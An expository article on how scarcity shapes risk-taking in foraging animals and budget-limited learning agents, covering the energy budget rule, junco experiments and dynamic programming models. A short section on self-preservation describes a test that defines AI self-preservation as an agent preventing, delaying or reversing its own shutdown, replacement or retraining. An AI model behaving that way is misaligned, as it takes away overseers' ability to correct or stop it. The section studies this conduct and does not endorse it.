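# How scarcity affects self-preservation and risk-taking in animals and learning agents

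## Choosing between a sure and a variable payoff when resources can run out

Animals, companies and some computer programs depend on a stock of food, money or energy and can't keep going when it runs out. Around 1980, biologists began studying how foraging animals choose between a steady payoff and a variable one, and artificial intelligence researchers now study the same choice in the agents they build. When an agent's stock is shrinking, the best response can be to gamble, play safe or carry on as before, depending on what the agent needs and what it still has to lose.

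In the simplest case, a small bird at dusk has time for one more meal before a night in which it cannot feed, and it can eat at either of two places. One always holds three seeds, and the other holds either none or six, with equal probability. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) reports that most animals tested with a choice like this prefer one option to the other. A rufous hummingbird weighs about 3.5 grams and feeds every ten to fifteen minutes from dawn to dusk, and a few poor choices can leave it without enough energy to survive the night.

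Suppose the bird needs two seeds to survive the night. Three seeds for certain will save it, while the variable place will kill it half the time. Now suppose the night is colder and it needs five. Three seeds mean certain death, and the variable place offers an even chance of living. The average payoff is three seeds throughout, but the chance of survival is not the same:

| Seeds needed | Survival with three for certain | Survival with none or six |
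|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 50% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 0% |

In the top and bottom rows, survival gives the bird no reason to prefer either place, because it either has already eaten enough or is so short of food that even six seeds would not save it. An animal that maximized only its average intake would be indifferent in every row, and many foraging models before 1980 assumed such an animal.

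### Value functions

A seed is worth more to some birds than to others, and the average payoff doesn't account for this. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, write V(x) for the value to an animal of having x units of energy. V usually stands for reproductive value in evolutionary work (roughly, the offspring the animal can still expect to contribute) and for utility in economics. An agent that maximizes expected value compares options by the average of V over their outcomes, which can differ a good deal from V at the average outcome.

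The shape of the curve decides which way the difference goes. A function is concave if it lies on or above the straight line joining any two of its points, as when each extra unit adds less than the one before. It is convex if it lies on or below that line, as when each unit adds more. Jensen's inequality is the general result: for a concave V and a variable payoff X,

E[V(X)] ≤ V(E[X]),

where E stands for the average over outcomes. Under a concave curve the steady option is therefore worth at least as much as a variable one with the same mean. For a convex curve the inequality is reversed.

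*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha, 2011) describes an animal that can either take five units of food for certain or go where it has an equal chance of getting nine units, if no predator turns up, or one unit, if it has to flee. If value is the square root of food, a concave function, the sure option is worth √5, about 2.24, and the variable one is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the animal should take the five units. If value is instead the square of food, a convex function, the sure option is worth 25 and the variable one (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so the animal should gamble.

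The same numbers can be used to measure how strong the preference is. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent would accept in its place. With the square root, it is 4 units, since √4 = 2, so the animal would accept one unit less than the average to avoid the uncertainty. With the square, it is about 6.4 units, so the animal would need about 1.4 units more than the average to give up the gamble.

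For the bird at dusk, value is a step function of the number of seeds it eats. Value is zero below the number it needs and fixed from that number up. A variable meal is therefore better when a sure meal would fall just short of the need, since it might provide enough, and worse when a sure meal would just meet the need, since it might provide too little. If the value function has more than one step, an animal may prefer moderate variability to either none or a lot. Houston and Rosenström give the example of an animal that gets a value of 5 from enough food to survive and 7 from enough to survive and breed immediately. A steady option that provides only enough to survive has a value of 5. A moderately variable option that always ensures survival and allows breeding half the time has an expected value of 6. A highly variable option that leads to breeding or death with equal probability has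 an expected value of 3.5.

Scarcity can therefore make an agent more or less willing to take risks without changing its underlying preferences, by moving it to another part of the same curve. Suppose the animal with the square-root function has a reserve of 100 units and faces the same choice between five more units and an even chance of one or nine. It would give up only about 0.04 units to avoid the variability, compared with a full unit when it had no reserve. Scarcity makes this animal more cautious, but it leads the bird facing a threshold to gamble.

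### Three meanings of risk

In foraging theory and economics, risk usually means variability, the spread of an option's payoffs around their mean. A risk-averse agent prefers the steadier of two options with equal means, a risk-prone agent prefers the more variable one, and a risk-neutral agent has no preference. In ordinary speech, and in much of engineering and medicine, risk means the possibility of harm. *The two faces of risk* (Autzen, 2023) shows that, in the example of the bird, the option with more risk in one sense can have less in the other. When the bird needs two seeds, the steady option has both the smaller spread and the smaller chance of death, but when it needs five, gambling lowers its chance of death despite the larger spread. "Danger" is a better word for the chance that an action kills or terminates the agent, and it leaves "risk" free for variability.

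Researchers working on artificial agents use "risk" and related terms in different ways. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) define risk as the probability of ending in an error state, such as an explosion in a chemical plant. They note that a controller that heads for the error states as fast as it can may get consistently bad returns, which vary no more than those of a controller that heads for the goal. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) call an agent risk-seeking if it ranks actions by their possible gains alone, however bad the possible losses, and risk-averse if it picks the action most likely to keep it going. By that definition, the bird that gambles for its five seeds is risk-averse. The researchers acknowledge that this differs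 from standard usage, but readers still have to translate the terms when comparing the results with a foraging study.

Some argue that an agent can like or dislike gambling itself, apart from how much it values the payoffs. Okasha retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson in which a professional gambler can choose between one copy of a book and a coin toss for three copies or nothing. He takes the single copy. An economist concludes that he is risk-averse, but the gambler objects that he gambles for a living and just has no use for a second copy. The French economist Maurice Allais had similarly argued in 1952 that an agent's attitude to wealth is separate from its attitude to risk. The orthodox reply is that a utility function only summarizes an agent's preferences, so having a concave utility function is the same thing as being risk-averse.

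That reply is stronger for people choosing books than for birds choosing seeds. An animal's reproductive value depends on its survival and offspring, and a biologist can in principle calculate it without watching the animal choose, then check whether the animal gambles more than its circumstances warrant. The same goes for an artificial agent whose designer has written down the quantity it is supposed to maximize.

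Whichever sense is meant, an animal can accept a gamble without being risk-prone. The animal with the square-root function is risk-averse, yet it should give up five units for an even chance of one or sixteen, because the gamble's expected value to it is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, compared with 2.24 for the sure five. The gamble's average is high enough to make up for its spread. Houston and Rosenström make a related criticism of an experiment in which dogs and wolves chose between a pellet of dry food and an option that yielded either a food they liked better or a stone. The wolves preferred the second option, but this does not show that they like variability, because the options also differed in the kind of food. A sound test needs options with equal means in a single currency, or at least a way to correct for the difference.

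### The same choice in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. For the bird, the state would be its reserve and the time left before dark, and the actions would be the two feeding places. A policy is the rule that assigns actions to states, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward. In a terminal state, such as death, the agent can no longer act or earn rewards. The horizon is the number of future steps that count toward the total.

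To put the bird into this form, a designer has to decide what the reward measures. If the reward is one for a bird alive at dawn and zero for a dead one, the expected reward is the survival chance in the table, and a bird that needs five seeds should gamble. If the reward counts seeds eaten and the horizon is a single meal, the two places have the same expected reward, and survival doesn't affect the choice. Over a month of meals, survival matters again even though the reward still counts only seeds, because a dead bird eats nothing for the rest of the month. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study agents of this last type, for which the designer specifies no attitude to risk. Rewards add to the agent's budget or draw it down, and the agent must stop once the budget reaches zero.

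Agents also learn about running out in different ways. Geibel and Wysotzki describe the usual practice for tasks that end, which is to restart training whenever the agent reaches a terminal state. A program can therefore fail thousands of times and learn from each failure. A bird that starves gets no second attempt, so its response to the threat of starvation has to come from natural selection or from hungry days that it survived. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, may never have run short of anything in training and may only read in its prompt, the text it receives as instructions, that its money or energy is low. Houston and Rosenström report that people who read a description of a gamble tend to give its rare outcomes too much weight, while those who learn the odds from experience tend to give them too little. Scarcity described in a prompt and scarcity experienced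 in training may likewise have different effects.

### Self-preservation as conduct

"Self-preservation" suggests an instinct or a fear, both of which are hard to establish in a bird and harder in a program. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about the agent itself, avoids this difficulty by defining the term through behavior. An agent shows self-preservation when it prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The definition makes no claim about intent, and the test records the agent's stated reasons separately because they can differ from whatever drives its actions. Checking the facts or trying a legitimate lesser remedy first does not count as self-preservation, nor does declining to take part in the scenario or doing the whole task badly.

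That definition suits agents that someone can switch off. A broader definition also covers animals and programs with limited budgets. It defines self-preservation as behavior that keeps an agent alive or running but sets back another of its aims. Without that conflict, self-preservation would be hard to observe, because nearly anything an agent does well helps it continue.

A bird that puts survival first may avoid a gamble or take one, depending on how many seeds it needs and what its options are. Suppose it needs two seeds and can choose between three for certain and an even chance of none or eight. The gamble averages four seeds, but taking the three guarantees survival. Now suppose it needs five seeds and can choose between four for certain and an even chance of none or six. The gamble averages only three seeds, but it raises the chance of survival from zero to one half. In both cases,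 the choice that favors survival yields one seed fewer on average.

Whether scarcity changes an agent's attitude to risk is therefore a separate question from whether it leads the agent to sacrifice other aims in order to keep going. For example, a language model might start to bet more heavily when it reads that its budget is nearly gone, but still not resist when someone tries to shut it down.

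Four views differ on how scarcity affects the choice between a sure and a variable payoff. Foraging theorists proposed the energy budget rule, by which an animal should gamble if it expects to fall short of what it needs to survive and play safe otherwise. Biologists who model decisions over a longer period find that low reserves can instead favor caution, because one bad outcome may kill an animal that could otherwise have lived longer. Researchers studying budget-limited artificial agents show that reward maximization alone can produce shifts in both directions. The reward still available after surviving (the continuation value) favors safety, while the cap on what the agent can lose (its limited liability) favors the gamble. Other researchers attribute risk preferences to how animals learn about their options and perceive amounts, in which case a hungrier bird may choose exactly as a well-fed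 one does.

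## The case that scarcity makes gambling the best choice

The energy budget rule arose because early foraging models could not distinguish between food sources with the same average yield. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, gives the example of two sources that both supply an average of 10 joules a minute, but with standard deviations (a measure of spread around the mean) of 10 joules and 1,000 joules.

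Animals' preferences between constant and variable rewards seemed to conflict. Psychologists often worked with severely deprived birds and mammals, which usually chose variable rewards. In the field, two species of nectar-feeding insects chose constant rewards when nectar was abundant, as did hummingbirds that dominated their rivals. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, suggested that hunger could explain the difference, because starved animals gamble on variable rewards while well-fed ones choose constant rewards. He and several other biologists had reasoned that each choice would give the animal its best chance of getting enough food.

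### Experiments with juncos

Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published the first direct test in 1980. They offered yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, a choice between two feeding stations. One always supplied the same number of seeds, and the other supplied a varying number with the same average. The five birds tested while food was arriving fast enough to meet their needs for the day preferred the constant station. The four tested while it was arriving too slowly preferred the variable one. Two of the seven birds were in both groups, and their preferences switched.

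Caraco followed this with 84 experiments on four dark-eyed juncos. Each bird had its own aviary, with a feeding station on either side and a perch midway between them. Each experiment began with 24 learning trials in which only one station at a time held food. The bird visited each station 12 times and got the same total number of seeds from both. It then made 25 free choices. Caraco counted a preference only if the bird chose the same station at least 18 times, which an indifferent bird would do less than 5% of the time. He also checked every three weeks that no bird favored one side of its aviary.

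To set the birds' energy budgets, Caraco first measured how much they ate when food was unlimited. At 10°C, with the lights on for ten hours, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. It ate 163 in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 for the remaining eight and a half hours. He then withheld food for one, two or four hours before feeding the bird at a fixed rate. The table shows how many seeds each schedule would have supplied by the time the lights went out, and how many experiments ended in each preference.

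| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterward | Seeds expected (602 needed) | Preferred constant | No preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Caraco also varied the size of the gamble. The constant reward ranged from one seed to six, and the variable reward ranged from an even chance of one or three seeds to an even chance of none or twelve. Birds on a positive budget chose the constant station more often as the variable reward's variance grew relative to its mean, up to about 90% of the time. Birds on a negative budget preferred the variable station at nearly every combination of rewards.

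The 84 experiments used only four birds, so they are far from 84 independent tests. Still, both birds that went through all three treatments switched toward the variable station when food became scarce. They moved back toward indifference when Caraco later put them on a balanced budget, so the change was not simply drift over time.

A harder problem is that the hungry birds also waited longer between trials. If the average reward is three seeds, a supply of 120 seeds an hour means one trial every 90 seconds, while a supply of 60 means one every three minutes. Houston and Rosenström point out that the time between trials can itself affect how an animal responds to variability. The hungry birds may have gambled partly because of the longer wait.

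In 1990, Caraco and other colleagues changed the temperature instead. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a certain three seeds and an even chance of none or six. The researchers calculated that an average of three seeds per trial would maintain a bird's weight at 19°C but not at 1°C. The juncos preferred the certain option at 19°C and the gamble at 1°C. Bateson calls this the clearest demonstration that an animal's energy budget affects its response to risk. The mean and spread of the seeds were the same at both temperatures, so neither can explain the switch. Cold might affect a bird in other ways, but the juncos' preference changed in the direction the rule predicts.

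### Stephens's model of survival

David Stephens formulated the rule mathematically in 1981. He modeled a small bird that forages through a winter's day and then must survive a night without feeding. The bird eats many times during the day rather than once, and its chance of survival depends on the total amount of food it gets.

Let x be the bird's reserve at dusk and R the reserve it needs to survive the night. In the model, x follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Stephens and Charnov (1982) gave a reason for this assumption in *Optimal foraging*. If an animal finds food at random but at a constant average rate, the distribution of its total energy gain approaches a bell curve as the gains accumulate.

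The mean μ is the reserve at the start of the day plus the average rate of gain multiplied by the time spent foraging. A bird can therefore expect a shortfall if it starts the day thin, food is poor or the day is short. A cold night has the same effect by raising R. In the model, all these causes of scarcity act through the gap between μ and R.

The next step is to express that gap in standard deviations:

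z = (R − μ)/σ.

If the bird expects to have more than it needs, z is negative. If it expects to fall short, z is positive. The probability of surviving the night is

f = P(x > R) = 1 − Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Since Φ rises with z, the bird's best option is the one with the lowest z. The danger of starvation is Φ(z) itself. On a negative budget, gambling increases variability but reduces danger, which is the contrast that Autzen draws between the two meanings of risk.

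Now hold the mean fixed and let the bird choose only the spread. Differentiating z with respect to σ gives

∂z/∂σ = (μ − R)/σ²,

and the effect on survival is therefore

∂f/∂σ = −φ(z)(μ − R)/σ²,

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Both φ(z) and σ² are positive, so the direction of the effect depends only on whether μ is above or below R. When μ is above R, every increase in spread lowers the chance of survival, and the bird should choose the smallest σ it can get. When μ is below R, every increase raises the chance of survival, and the bird should choose the largest.

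Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, call this result the extreme variance rule. They treat the energy budget rule as the special case in which the steadiest option has no spread. A bird that chooses that option is certain to survive if its mean reserve is above the threshold and certain to die if it is below.

Suppose R is 1 and the variable option has a standard deviation of 0.33. A bird with a mean reserve of 1.1 is certain to survive if it chooses the steady option. If it gambles, z is −0.1/0.33, or about −0.30, and its chance of survival drops to about 0.62. A bird with a mean reserve of 0.9 is certain to die if it chooses the steady option, but gambling gives it a chance of about 0.38. Gambling therefore changes each bird's chance of survival by about 38 percentage points, in opposite directions, although their mean reserves differ by only 0.2 units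 of food.

As σ grows, z approaches zero and the hungrier bird's chance of survival rises toward one half, but it stays below one half as long as μ is below R. This limit comes from the symmetry of the bell curve, and a lopsided gamble can do better. Suppose a bird needs five seeds and can choose an 80% chance of five and a 20% chance of none. That gamble averages four seeds, and the bird survives 80% of the time. An even chance of none or eight also averages four seeds and has four times the variance, but the bird survives only half the time. Choosing the largest variance is therefore a good rule for a bird expecting a shortfall only when the distributions of its options have roughly the same shape.

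The model also covers options with different averages, since the best one still has the lowest z. In this example R is again 1:

| Mean reserve | Standard deviation | z | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | −2 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 84% |

The bird should take the more variable option in the top two rows and the steadier one in the bottom two. Each of these choices gives it less food on average but a better chance of survival.

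Such conflicts may not arise often in the wild. Stephens and Charnov use a worked example to suggest that the mean and variance of natural food sources may be related in a way that makes maximizing energy and avoiding starvation lead to similar choices. If so, an animal could do nearly as well by choosing the food source with the highest average, and watching it forage would not reveal which aim it was pursuing. This is a good reason to use artificial feeding stations with equal means, as the junco experiments did. In his thesis, *Stochasticity in foraging theory*, Stephens concluded that minimizing the chance of starvation accounts for at least some of the preferences that animals had shown.

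### How much depends on the choice

The energy budget rule gives the same advice to a bird that will barely survive and to one with a large surplus. Both should play safe, but the second has much less to lose by gambling. Lim and colleagues proposed a gradual version of the rule to take account of this. They measure how strongly an animal should care about variability by

S = [U(μ, σ) − U(μ, 0)]/ΔU_max,

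where U(μ, σ) is the expected fitness from the variable option, U(μ, 0) is the expected fitness from a steady option with the same mean, and ΔU_max is the largest difference possible. Dividing by that maximum keeps the measure the same whatever units fitness is in. A positive S favors the gamble and a negative S favors the steady option.

In Stephens's model, fitness is proportional to the chance of survival, so the largest possible difference is 1 and S is simply the difference in survival between the two options. On a positive budget, the steady option guarantees survival and the gamble loses Φ(z). On a negative budget, the steady option guarantees death and the gamble gains 1 − Φ(z). One expression gives the size of the difference on both sides of the threshold:

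|S| = Φ(−|μ − R|/σ).

It is close to one half when the mean is just above or below the threshold, and shrinks toward zero as the mean moves away in either direction. With R = 1 and σ = 0.33, the values are as follows.

| Mean reserve | Survival, steady option | Survival, variable option | Advantage of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
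| 1.1 | 1 | 0.619 | 0.381 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| 2.3 | 1 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 |

For a very well-fed bird, or one that will almost certainly starve, the choice makes hardly any difference, so the model gives no reason to expect a strong preference. Lim and colleagues add that weak selection for the right choice isn't selection for indifference. An animal far from the threshold could prefer either option and lose very little, and something outside the model might decide which.

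A bird with enough food to survive may still do best to gamble if it needs more to breed. Lim and colleagues use a version of the model, developed by the biologist Andrew Hurly, that adds a higher threshold for successful reproduction. Suppose the bird needs 1 unit of energy to survive and 3 to breed, and the two outcomes have equal weight. If its mean reserve is 2.9, the steady option ensures survival but rules out breeding, for a score of 0.5. A gamble with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 lowers the chance of survival to about 97% but raises the chance of breeding to 46%, for a score of about 0.72. The bird should gamble, even though it expects nearly three times the food it needs for the night, because only the gamble gives it a chance of getting enough energy to breed.

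The gradual version makes some negative results less damaging to the theory. An experiment that finds no preference in well-fed animals may only show that they had nothing at stake. But an experiment on animals far from the threshold can't do much to support the theory either. A good test would keep the animals close to the threshold and estimate their distance from it in standard deviations.

A rough calculation from Caraco's figures for dark-eyed juncos is hard to reconcile with the survival model. A bird on the negative budget could expect 270 of the 602 seeds it needed. If the average reward was three seeds, it had time for about 90 more choices before the lights went out. Even if it had chosen the variable option (none or six seeds) every time and always won, it would have collected only 540 seeds. By the model's standards, the bird could not have survived whatever it chose, yet birds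 on this budget strongly preferred the variable option in 19 of 20 experiments.

Birds on the positive budget were about as far above the threshold as birds on the negative budget were below it. With the same rewards, a bird that gambled for the rest of the day would have collected 900 seeds on average, with a standard deviation of about 52. The average surplus of 298 seeds was nearly six standard deviations, so the chance of a shortfall was negligible. In most of the experiments, these birds clearly preferred the constant option. We can't conclude much from the balanced treatment, because it lies where the predicted preference reverses. The expected shortfall was only 17 seeds, less than the standard error of about 40 in the estimate of a junco's daily needs.

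The true survival threshold was probably below 602 seeds, because that amount kept a junco's weight constant, and a bird with some fat could lose weight and still live through the night. But a threshold low enough to make the gamble worthwhile at 270 seeds would make the birds expecting 900 even safer, so lowering the threshold can't explain both preferences.

Juncos more plausibly follow a rule of thumb, such as gambling whenever food arrives too slowly to meet their needs. Natural selection could favor such a rule if most shortfalls in the wild are small enough for a lucky run to cover. If so, the evolutionary argument still holds, and the experiments support the predicted direction of the birds' preferences, but they do not show that a junco's preference tracks its actual chance of living until morning.

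### What the argument assumes

The case for gambling assumes a single deadline at dusk, before which the bird's reserve can fall to any level without harm. If the bird could starve in the afternoon, a run of bad luck might kill it before a later success could save it, and caution could be better even on a negative budget. The overnight deadline is realistic for a small bird in winter, but a larger animal can usually survive a day without food. Lim and colleagues therefore consider large species less suitable for testing the rule. Their point is relevant to the later experiments, which have given the rule mixed support.

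The basic model also has only one threshold, R, which the bird can't change. Energy beyond R has no value, so a bird that barely survives the night is as well off as one that wakes up fat. A reviewer of Caraco's paper noted that the experiments had placed birds from a good environment in a temporary shortage, and that an animal that was always short of food might do better to reduce its energy needs and continue to avoid risk. Rufous hummingbirds save energy at night by entering torpor, a state of lowered metabolism. In the model, a bird with a mean reserve of 0.9 that cuts its overnight needs from 1 to 0.8 moves from a negative budget to a positive one and no longer has any reason to gamble.

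The bird also has to know the odds. The model takes μ and σ as given, but a junco has to estimate them from experience. Caraco's birds had only 12 learning visits to each station before the choices began to count. Mistakes can be dangerous near the threshold. A bird with a mean reserve of 1.1 that believes the figure is 0.9 will gamble, and its chance of survival will fall from 100% to 62%.

Uncertainty about the odds may also explain why the juncos rarely chose the same station every time. Caraco suspected that they were sampling the less attractive one in case it had improved, as food sources in nature often do. His data could not rule out that they were dividing their visits between the stations to get a level of risk they liked. If so, they weren't following the extreme variance rule, which always favors either the highest or the lowest variance available.

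Finally, the bird makes a single choice and keeps to it all day. Houston and Rosenström note that if it can choose again after each meal, the rule still holds at each decision, provided that the bird compares the threshold with the reserve it now expects to have at dusk. But the value of energy is a step only at dusk. Earlier in the day it is a smooth S-shaped curve, because a bird below R still has time to make up the difference. Lim and colleagues had argued that economists' standard index of risk aversion, calculated from the slope and curvature of the value function, is undefined in this model because a step has neither. Houston and Rosenström reply that the index should be calculated from the curve at the time of the decision, where it is defined.

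## The case that scarcity makes caution the best choice when there is a future to protect

If a bird can starve during the day as well as overnight, it may lose every meal it could still have eaten when a gamble fails, so its best choice depends on both its reserve and how much of the day is left. In the 1980s, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston built models in which an animal chooses repeatedly and can change its choice as its reserve rises or falls. Marc Mangel and Colin Clark presented a similar approach in a 1988 book. In *Risk-Sensitive Foraging* (1992), McNamara and Houston reviewed these state-dependent models and concluded that no single prediction holds for all animals.

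### Working backward from dusk

Researchers usually solve state-dependent models by backward induction, also called dynamic programming. They start with the last choice before dusk, which is the easiest because no other choice follows it, and calculate the bird's best chance of survival for each possible level of reserves. Those chances then serve as the payoffs for the choice before, and so on back to dawn. Researchers often add a forward calculation, as in *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, to see what happens to animals that follow the best policy.

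In McNamara and Houston's simplest model, an animal finds no food, one item or two items in each period, and uses up one. Its reserve x therefore falls by one, stays the same or rises by one. If option i has a probability qᵢ of yielding nothing and pᵢ of yielding two items, the animal's best chance of survival with n choices left is

Vₙ(x) = maxᵢ [qᵢVₙ₋₁(x − 1) + (1 − pᵢ − qᵢ)Vₙ₋₁(x) + pᵢVₙ₋₁(x + 1)].

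Vₙ(0) is always zero, because an animal with no reserve is dead. At dusk, V₀(x) is 1 if the animal has enough reserve for the night and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a bird needs four units at dusk and can feed at either of two places. The steady place yields one seed 80% of the time and two seeds 20% of the time. The variable place yields nothing 30% of the time, one seed 20% of the time and two seeds 50% of the time. Both average 1.2 seeds, so the bird's average net gain is 0.2 units per period at either place. The table shows the better choice and the bird's chance of surviving the night.

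| Choices left | Reserve of 1 | Reserve of 2 | Reserve of 3 | Reserve of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no chance | no chance | variable, 50.0% | steady, 100% |
| 2 | no chance | variable, 25.0% | either, 60.0% | steady, 100% |
| 3 | variable, 12.5% | variable, 35.0% | variable, 69.5% | steady, 100% |
| 4 | variable, 20.0% | variable, 45.5% | steady, 75.6% | steady, 100% |
| 5 | variable, 26.8% | variable, 52.9% | steady, 80.5% | steady, 100% |
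| 6 | steady, 32.0% | variable, 58.8% | steady, 84.4% | steady, 100% |
| 7 | steady, 37.4% | steady, 64.0% | steady, 87.5% | steady, 100% |

With one choice left, a bird with three units must find two seeds to survive. The chance of that is 20% at the steady place and 50% at the variable one, so it should gamble. A bird with four units only has to avoid losing one, and the steady place guarantees that. If a bird with two units and two choices left finds two seeds, it will have three units and a 50% chance from there. Its chance of survival is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if it starts at the variable place and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% if it starts at the steady one.

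Farther from dusk, caution becomes the best choice at lower reserves too. With six choices left, a bird with two units in reserve should gamble, but a bird with one or three should choose the steady place. With seven or more choices left, the steady place is best at every reserve level.

A bird with one unit of energy and seven choices left has a 37.4% chance of survival if it plays safe and a 35.8% chance if it gambles. Under the energy budget rule, however, it should gamble, because it can expect to have only 2.4 units at dusk. Gambling would be better, at 42.1% against 40.3%, if the bird could run out of energy during the day and make up the shortfall later. The danger of starving before dusk makes playing safe the better choice, although the difference is small and the bird will probably die either way.

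The same numbers show how the step in the value of food at dusk becomes a smooth curve. For these two places, the advantage of gambling is

0.3 × [Vₙ₋₁(x − 1) − 2Vₙ₋₁(x) + Vₙ₋₁(x + 1)],

which is positive where the value curve is convex and negative where it is concave. At dusk, reserves of one to four units are worth 0, 0, 0 and 100%. Seven choices earlier they are worth 37%, 64%, 88% and 100%, so each extra unit adds less than the one before and the curve is concave throughout. Houston and Rosenström describe a similar change over a series of days. With many days to go, value rises with reserves ever more slowly, because a bird that barely survives tonight starts tomorrow in danger.

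More realistic models with days and nights give a similar pattern. McNamara and Houston report that an animal whose food more than covers its needs should avoid risk near dawn, whatever its energy reserves. Near dusk, it should take risks only if its reserves are low, but not so low that it might starve immediately.

Being able to switch between options can itself raise an animal's chance of survival. Suppose an animal expects to reach exactly the reserve it needs at dusk. If it must keep to one option all day, it has an even chance of survival. McNamara showed that if it can switch freely, its chance rises to σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the steadier and the more variable options. If σ₂ is four times σ₁, the chance is 80%.

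### When food does not cover an animal's needs

Without a deadline at dusk, the best choice depends largely on whether the animal can find more food than it uses. Consider an animal that can feed at any hour, store any amount and die only by running out. If it keeps to one option for which p is greater than q, its chance of ever starving is

(q/p)ˣ.

An option with q = 0.1 and p = 0.3 has the same average gain as one with q = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Starting from three units, the animal has a 3.7% chance of starving with the steadier option and a 21.6% chance with the more variable one. Among options with the same positive average gain, the one with the least variance always has the lowest ratio q/p. Sabah Merad proved that an animal in this position can't do better by changing options as its reserve changes, so it should choose the least variable option even when it is nearly starving.

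A small bird can store only enough energy for a few days, so it never escapes the danger of starvation for good. McNamara found that caution is still best at every level of reserves as long as at least one option yields more energy than the bird uses. If every option yields less, the bird loses energy on average and needs good luck to keep going, so gambling may be best at low reserves, though caution remains best at high ones.

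McNamara and Houston calculated how many animals would die under different conditions when food falls short. The table gives deaths per 10,000 animals in each period, once the death rate has settled. Reserves cannot exceed 20 units.

| Options available | Average loss of 0.02 units | Average loss of 0.04 units |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance only (0.1) | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| High variance only (0.9) | 37.5 | 51.6 |
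| Both, with the best choice at each reserve | 14.8 | 29.4 |

With the larger shortfall, animals that can only play safe die at almost twice the rate of those that can only gamble. Animals that can do either, depending on their reserves, die at a much lower rate than both.

Interruptions to feeding, such as bad weather, can complicate the choice even when food is otherwise sufficient. In work on shrews, Christopher Barnard and colleagues gave an example in which an animal should play safe when its reserves are very low, gamble when they are somewhat higher, and play safe again when they are high. With very low reserves, it could starve even without an interruption. With somewhat more, the main danger is an interruption that outlasts its reserves, and a gamble may bring in enough food to survive one. But this pattern depends on how interruption lengths vary. If an interruption is equally likely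 to end in each period, caution is best at every level of reserves.

Houston and Rosenström therefore reject the claim that low reserves always make gambling the best choice, and the broader claim that people should take risks whenever they are far from something they want. They also doubt that a variable environment by itself favors a preference for variable options. Some researchers have argued that chimpanzees should be more risk-prone than bonobos because chimpanzees' food is less certain, while others have argued that lemurs should be risk-averse because Madagascar is unpredictable. The two groups draw opposite conclusions from similar premises. An animal might also cope with an uncertain food supply by hoarding or using less energy, rather than by changing how much risk it takes.

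Natural selection may also favor caution more strongly than gambling. Houston and McNamara multiplied the harm from a wrong choice in each state by the chance that an animal would be in that state. In their model, which has days, nights and enough food on average, playing safe when it should gamble can harm an animal about as much as the opposite mistake. But few animals are ever in a state where they should gamble. An animal that always played safe would die only slightly more often than one that always chose best, while one that always gambled would die much more often. Animals might therefore lack any tendency to gamble when hungry, even if gambling would sometimes help them.

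*Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (Halpern and Seeman, 2016) tests caution in a simulated winter of 500 steps. The animal can store up to 10 units and uses one per step to survive. The environment switches at random between good and sparse periods, which the animal cannot observe directly. The safe option averages 1.4 units in good periods and 1.2 in sparse ones, while the risky option averages 1.8 and 0.8. An animal that takes the safe option whenever it can survives about 91% of winters, practically the same as one that always knows which period it is in.

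In another version, the safe option averages 1.1 units throughout, so the animal has less to spare, and it can choose freely more often. An animal that always plays safe then survives about 70% of the time, compared with about 74% for one that sticks with the risky option after a large reward and abandons it after getting nothing. This second strategy ignores the animal's reserve and uses recent rewards as a clue to the environment, so its success supports keeping track of conditions rather than gambling when hungry.

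### Other causes of death and the chance to breed

Predators and disease may kill an animal however well it feeds. If this background mortality is the same for every option and the animal is only trying to survive, it doesn't change the best choice, because it lowers the animal's chance of survival by the same proportion under every option.

Breeding changes which option is best. In McNamara and Houston's model, an animal can store food up to a fixed limit and turns any excess into offspring. For options with the same average yield, the table compares this animal's best choice with that of an animal that only needs to survive.

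| What food is used for | Food exceeds needs, low reserve | Food exceeds needs, high reserve | Food falls short, low reserve | Food falls short, high reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | steady | steady | variable | steady |
| Survival and breeding, no background mortality | steady | steady | variable | variable |
| Survival and breeding, with background mortality | steady | variable | variable | variable |

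When food is plentiful but there is background mortality, theory predicts the opposite of the energy budget rule. An animal with a low reserve should play safe because it must survive long enough to breed, while one with a high reserve should gamble because a lucky meal lets it breed now and it may not live to breed later. Gambling becomes worthwhile at a lower reserve as the environment gets more dangerous.

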